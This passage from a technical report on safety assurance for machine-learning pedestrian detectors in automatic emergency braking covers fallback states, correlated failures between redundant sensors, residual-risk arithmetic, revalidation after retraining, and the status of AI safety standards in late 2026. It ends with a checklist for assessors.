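The last resort is a fallback state, which the car enters when conditions fall outside those its developers built the detector for. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a self-driving car uses a pedestrian detector only in daylight and returns control to a human driver when the light fades. With emergency braking the driver is already in control, so the obvious fallback is to switch the function off and show a warning. This prevents needless braking but leaves the driver, who may have come to rely on the system, as the only protection against H1. EASA (2026), in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, also says of aircraft that simply putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. That person also needs training, alerts and a workable way to take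 over.

Testing can show when the fallback should take over. Paterson and colleagues illustrate this with a detector that stops meeting its requirement when simulated fog exceeds 0.5 on their scale. The car can use that limit only if it can measure real fog on the same scale, preferably without relying on the detector that fog may cause to fail.

### Why two networks can miss the same person

If the second channel is another network trained on the same images, it will probably miss some of the same hard-to-detect pedestrians as the first. If each network misses 1 pedestrian in 100, multiplying the two rates gives a joint miss rate of 1 in 10,000, but this calculation assumes that every pedestrian is equally hard to detect.

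Let q(x) be the probability that a training run produces a detector that misses encounter x. Two networks from independent runs both miss that encounter with probability q(x)². Averaged over all encounters, this is

average of q² = (average of q)² + variance of q.

The first term on the right is the 1 in 10,000. The variance is the amount added because some encounters are harder than others. It is never negative, so identically trained networks can never do better on average than the result of the simple multiplication.

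The penalty can be large. Suppose 98% of encounters are easy, with q = 0.002, and 2% are hard, with q = 0.4. Each network still misses about 1% overall, and multiplying these rates predicts that both will miss the same pedestrian in about 1 of 10,000 encounters. The actual figure is about 32 of 10,000, and nearly all of those encounters are hard ones.

Two networks trained on the same data tend to have difficulty with the same encounters. Both have few training examples of people in dark clothing, learn from the same wrong labels and are trained to reduce the same average loss. A different network design may help with some encounters, but it cannot make up for a lack of wheelchair users in the training images.

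A radar is a better second channel because it does not depend on light or the colour of a coat. However, it can lose its independence from the camera during development. If engineers save money by using the camera detector to label the radar recordings automatically, they train the radar's software to treat the people the camera missed as absent. The carmaker should therefore run both channels on the same encounters and count the pedestrians that both miss, instead of calculating the number from two separate tests.

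### Adding up the remaining risk

Suppose 100,000 cars each meet one pedestrian a day, and the driver fails to brake in time in 1 of every 100,000 encounters. The detector misses 1 pedestrian in 100, and the radar misses 1 in 20. An encounter is unprotected if neither the driver nor the car brakes in time.

| Assumption | Unprotected encounters per year |
|---|---|
| Driver alone | 365 |
| Driver and detector, failing independently | 3.7 |
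| Driver, detector and radar, all failing independently | 0.2 |
| The radar misses 1 in 5 of the people whom the detector misses | 0.7 |
| In addition, the driver fails ten times as often with the people whom both sensors miss | 7.3 |

The last assumption is plausible, because a person in dark clothing at night is hard for the driver to see too. It raises the risk above the second row's figure for a car without radar, even though the system has one more safeguard. The radar may still be useful, but the table shows that the risk depends more on whether the safeguards fail together than on the miss rate of any one of them. The team should therefore focus on measuring how often they fail together.

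H2 needs the same arithmetic. If each car drives for an hour a day, one needless braking in 1,000 hours adds up to 36,500 a year across the fleet. If 1 in 1,000 of those leads to a rear-end collision, the fleet will have about 37 such collisions a year. They may be less severe than hitting a pedestrian, but an assessor who looks only at H1 would overlook the larger number. On these figures, the limit for needless braking is probably too loose.

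A named person with the authority to stop the release should decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The analyst should show that person which assumptions support the risk estimate and what would happen if they were wrong.

### What a change invalidates

Test results apply only to the set of parameters tested, while an analysis of the training process can remain valid after retraining, provided the process stays the same. This distinction is a good starting point for deciding what to repeat after retraining.

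| Change | What usually still holds | What the team has to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New seed, with the same data and settings | Hazards, requirements, checks of the data, analysis of the training steps | All tests and proofs for the detector, the comparison with the old detector's misses, and the count of misses shared with the radar |
| New or corrected data | Hazards and requirements, unless the data reveal a new condition | The work for a new seed, checks of the labels and the split, the multi-seed test, and the choice of settings tuned to the old data |
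| Compression | Checks of the data and analysis of the earlier training steps | All tests and proofs, with the compressed detector on the car's own computer |
| New threshold | Checks of the data and analysis of how training set the parameters | Tests for both H1 and H2, and the count of misses shared with the radar |
| New camera, country or kind of driver | The record of how the developers made the detector | The hazard analysis, the requirements, the mixture of test encounters and the tests |

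The size of a change to training is a poor guide to its effect, as Jordan's experiment with a single altered parameter showed, so small changes should not be exempt. Compression may also change how a model behaves. Paterson and colleagues call for their stop-sign detector to be verified again on the hardware that will go into the vehicle, because the detector has to move to a lighter software library that rounds its parameters.

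A safety case can also become outdated while the model stays the same. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer, for which a team had used AMLAS. Experience in deployment showed that the system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the tissue on its map. The original hazard analysis had not included this hazardous condition, so the team had to reconsider it. Checking only the model's accuracy would not have prompted the review, because the classification was correct.

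When a model keeps learning in service, each update undermines the evidence gathered on earlier versions. If 100,000 cars share one fixed detector and each car has one encounter a day, the manufacturer gets 100,000 encounters with that detector daily. If each car adjusts its own parameters overnight, the manufacturer gets only one encounter with each of 100,000 detectors, and all of them have changed by the next morning. The fixed limits in the supervising function still hold, but the measured miss rates and the count of shared misses no longer apply. A carmaker can avoid this by retraining centrally and testing each version before release. AMLAS is aimed mainly at models that finish learning before deployment.

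### Where the standards stand in December 2026

For cars, the main document is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800. It addresses dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in the vehicle's AI, and describes properties that developers can use in a safety argument. It concentrates on machine learning but does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. A carmaker still has to decide how many seeds to try and how much variation to accept.

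The document is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full International Standard. ISO has listed it for revision since February 10, 2026, and in October registered projects for a new series. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* is to define the concepts, and Part 2 is to contain general requirements and a safety life cycle, leaving details for methods such as machine learning to later parts. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* records a companion project that began in June. Until these are ready, teams will have to work from the 2024 text.

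ISO/IEC TS 22440, which applies across industries, is meant to turn the earlier guidance on AI and functional safety into requirements. According to ISO/IEC, Part 1 covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to design one, and conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. The supervising function for the brakes is an example of the last. The specification is still in draft. Voting and comments on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples of application, closed on April 11, 2026.

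Aviation also lacks a finished standard. EUROCAE, which develops standards for aviation equipment, opened a draft of ED-324 (also numbered ARP6983) for comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The responsible working group's page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a publication target of December 31, 2026. Supporting information and use cases are due in June 2027. The draft's title has changed from a "process standard" for products with AI to "considerations" for systems with machine learning, which may indicate a more modest document.

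EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. The agency's September paper explains that training falls within such rules because nobody can separate a model's behaviour from the data and learning process that produced it. EASA wants developers to show that a model meets its intended function, generalizes and is robust, and to link this evidence to the aircraft's safety assessment. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. The second proposal had not yet appeared when Ryan wrote in September.

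For medical devices, the FDA's 2025 draft guidance counts training and tuning as development rather than validation.

The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for high-risk systems, but companies now have more time to prepare for them. The Council gave final approval to amendments to the AI rules in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The new dates for the high-risk duties are December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). In aviation, the Act's requirements will arrive through the sector's own rules, and EASA describes its proposal as a response to them.

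A claim of conformity therefore needs a date and a version. A supplier who says in December 2026 that a product "meets ED-324" can only mean a draft. Conformity with ISO/PAS 8800 is a firmer claim, but it does not show whether the team trained the model with a second random seed.

### A list for judging an analysis

1. Choose one hazard and follow it down to a training step, then choose a training step and follow it up to a hazard. A gap in either direction is a finding.
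2. Ask for the results in the worst condition, and for the number of separate drives behind them.
3. Look for the rejected candidates and failed runs in the development log. A log that contains only the winner hides how the team chose it.
4. Ask what happened when the team trained again with other seeds.
5. Find out who has seen the test set and how often the team has used it.
6. Check that the parameters and threshold in the car are the ones that the team tested, after compression.
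7. Remove each outside safeguard from the argument in turn. If the remaining risk hardly changes, ask why it is there. If the risk rises sharply, ask for a measurement of how often that safeguard fails together with the others.
8. Ask which changes would reopen the analysis, and who decides.
9. Ask which finding came closest to stopping the release. A team that cannot name one may not have looked very hard.
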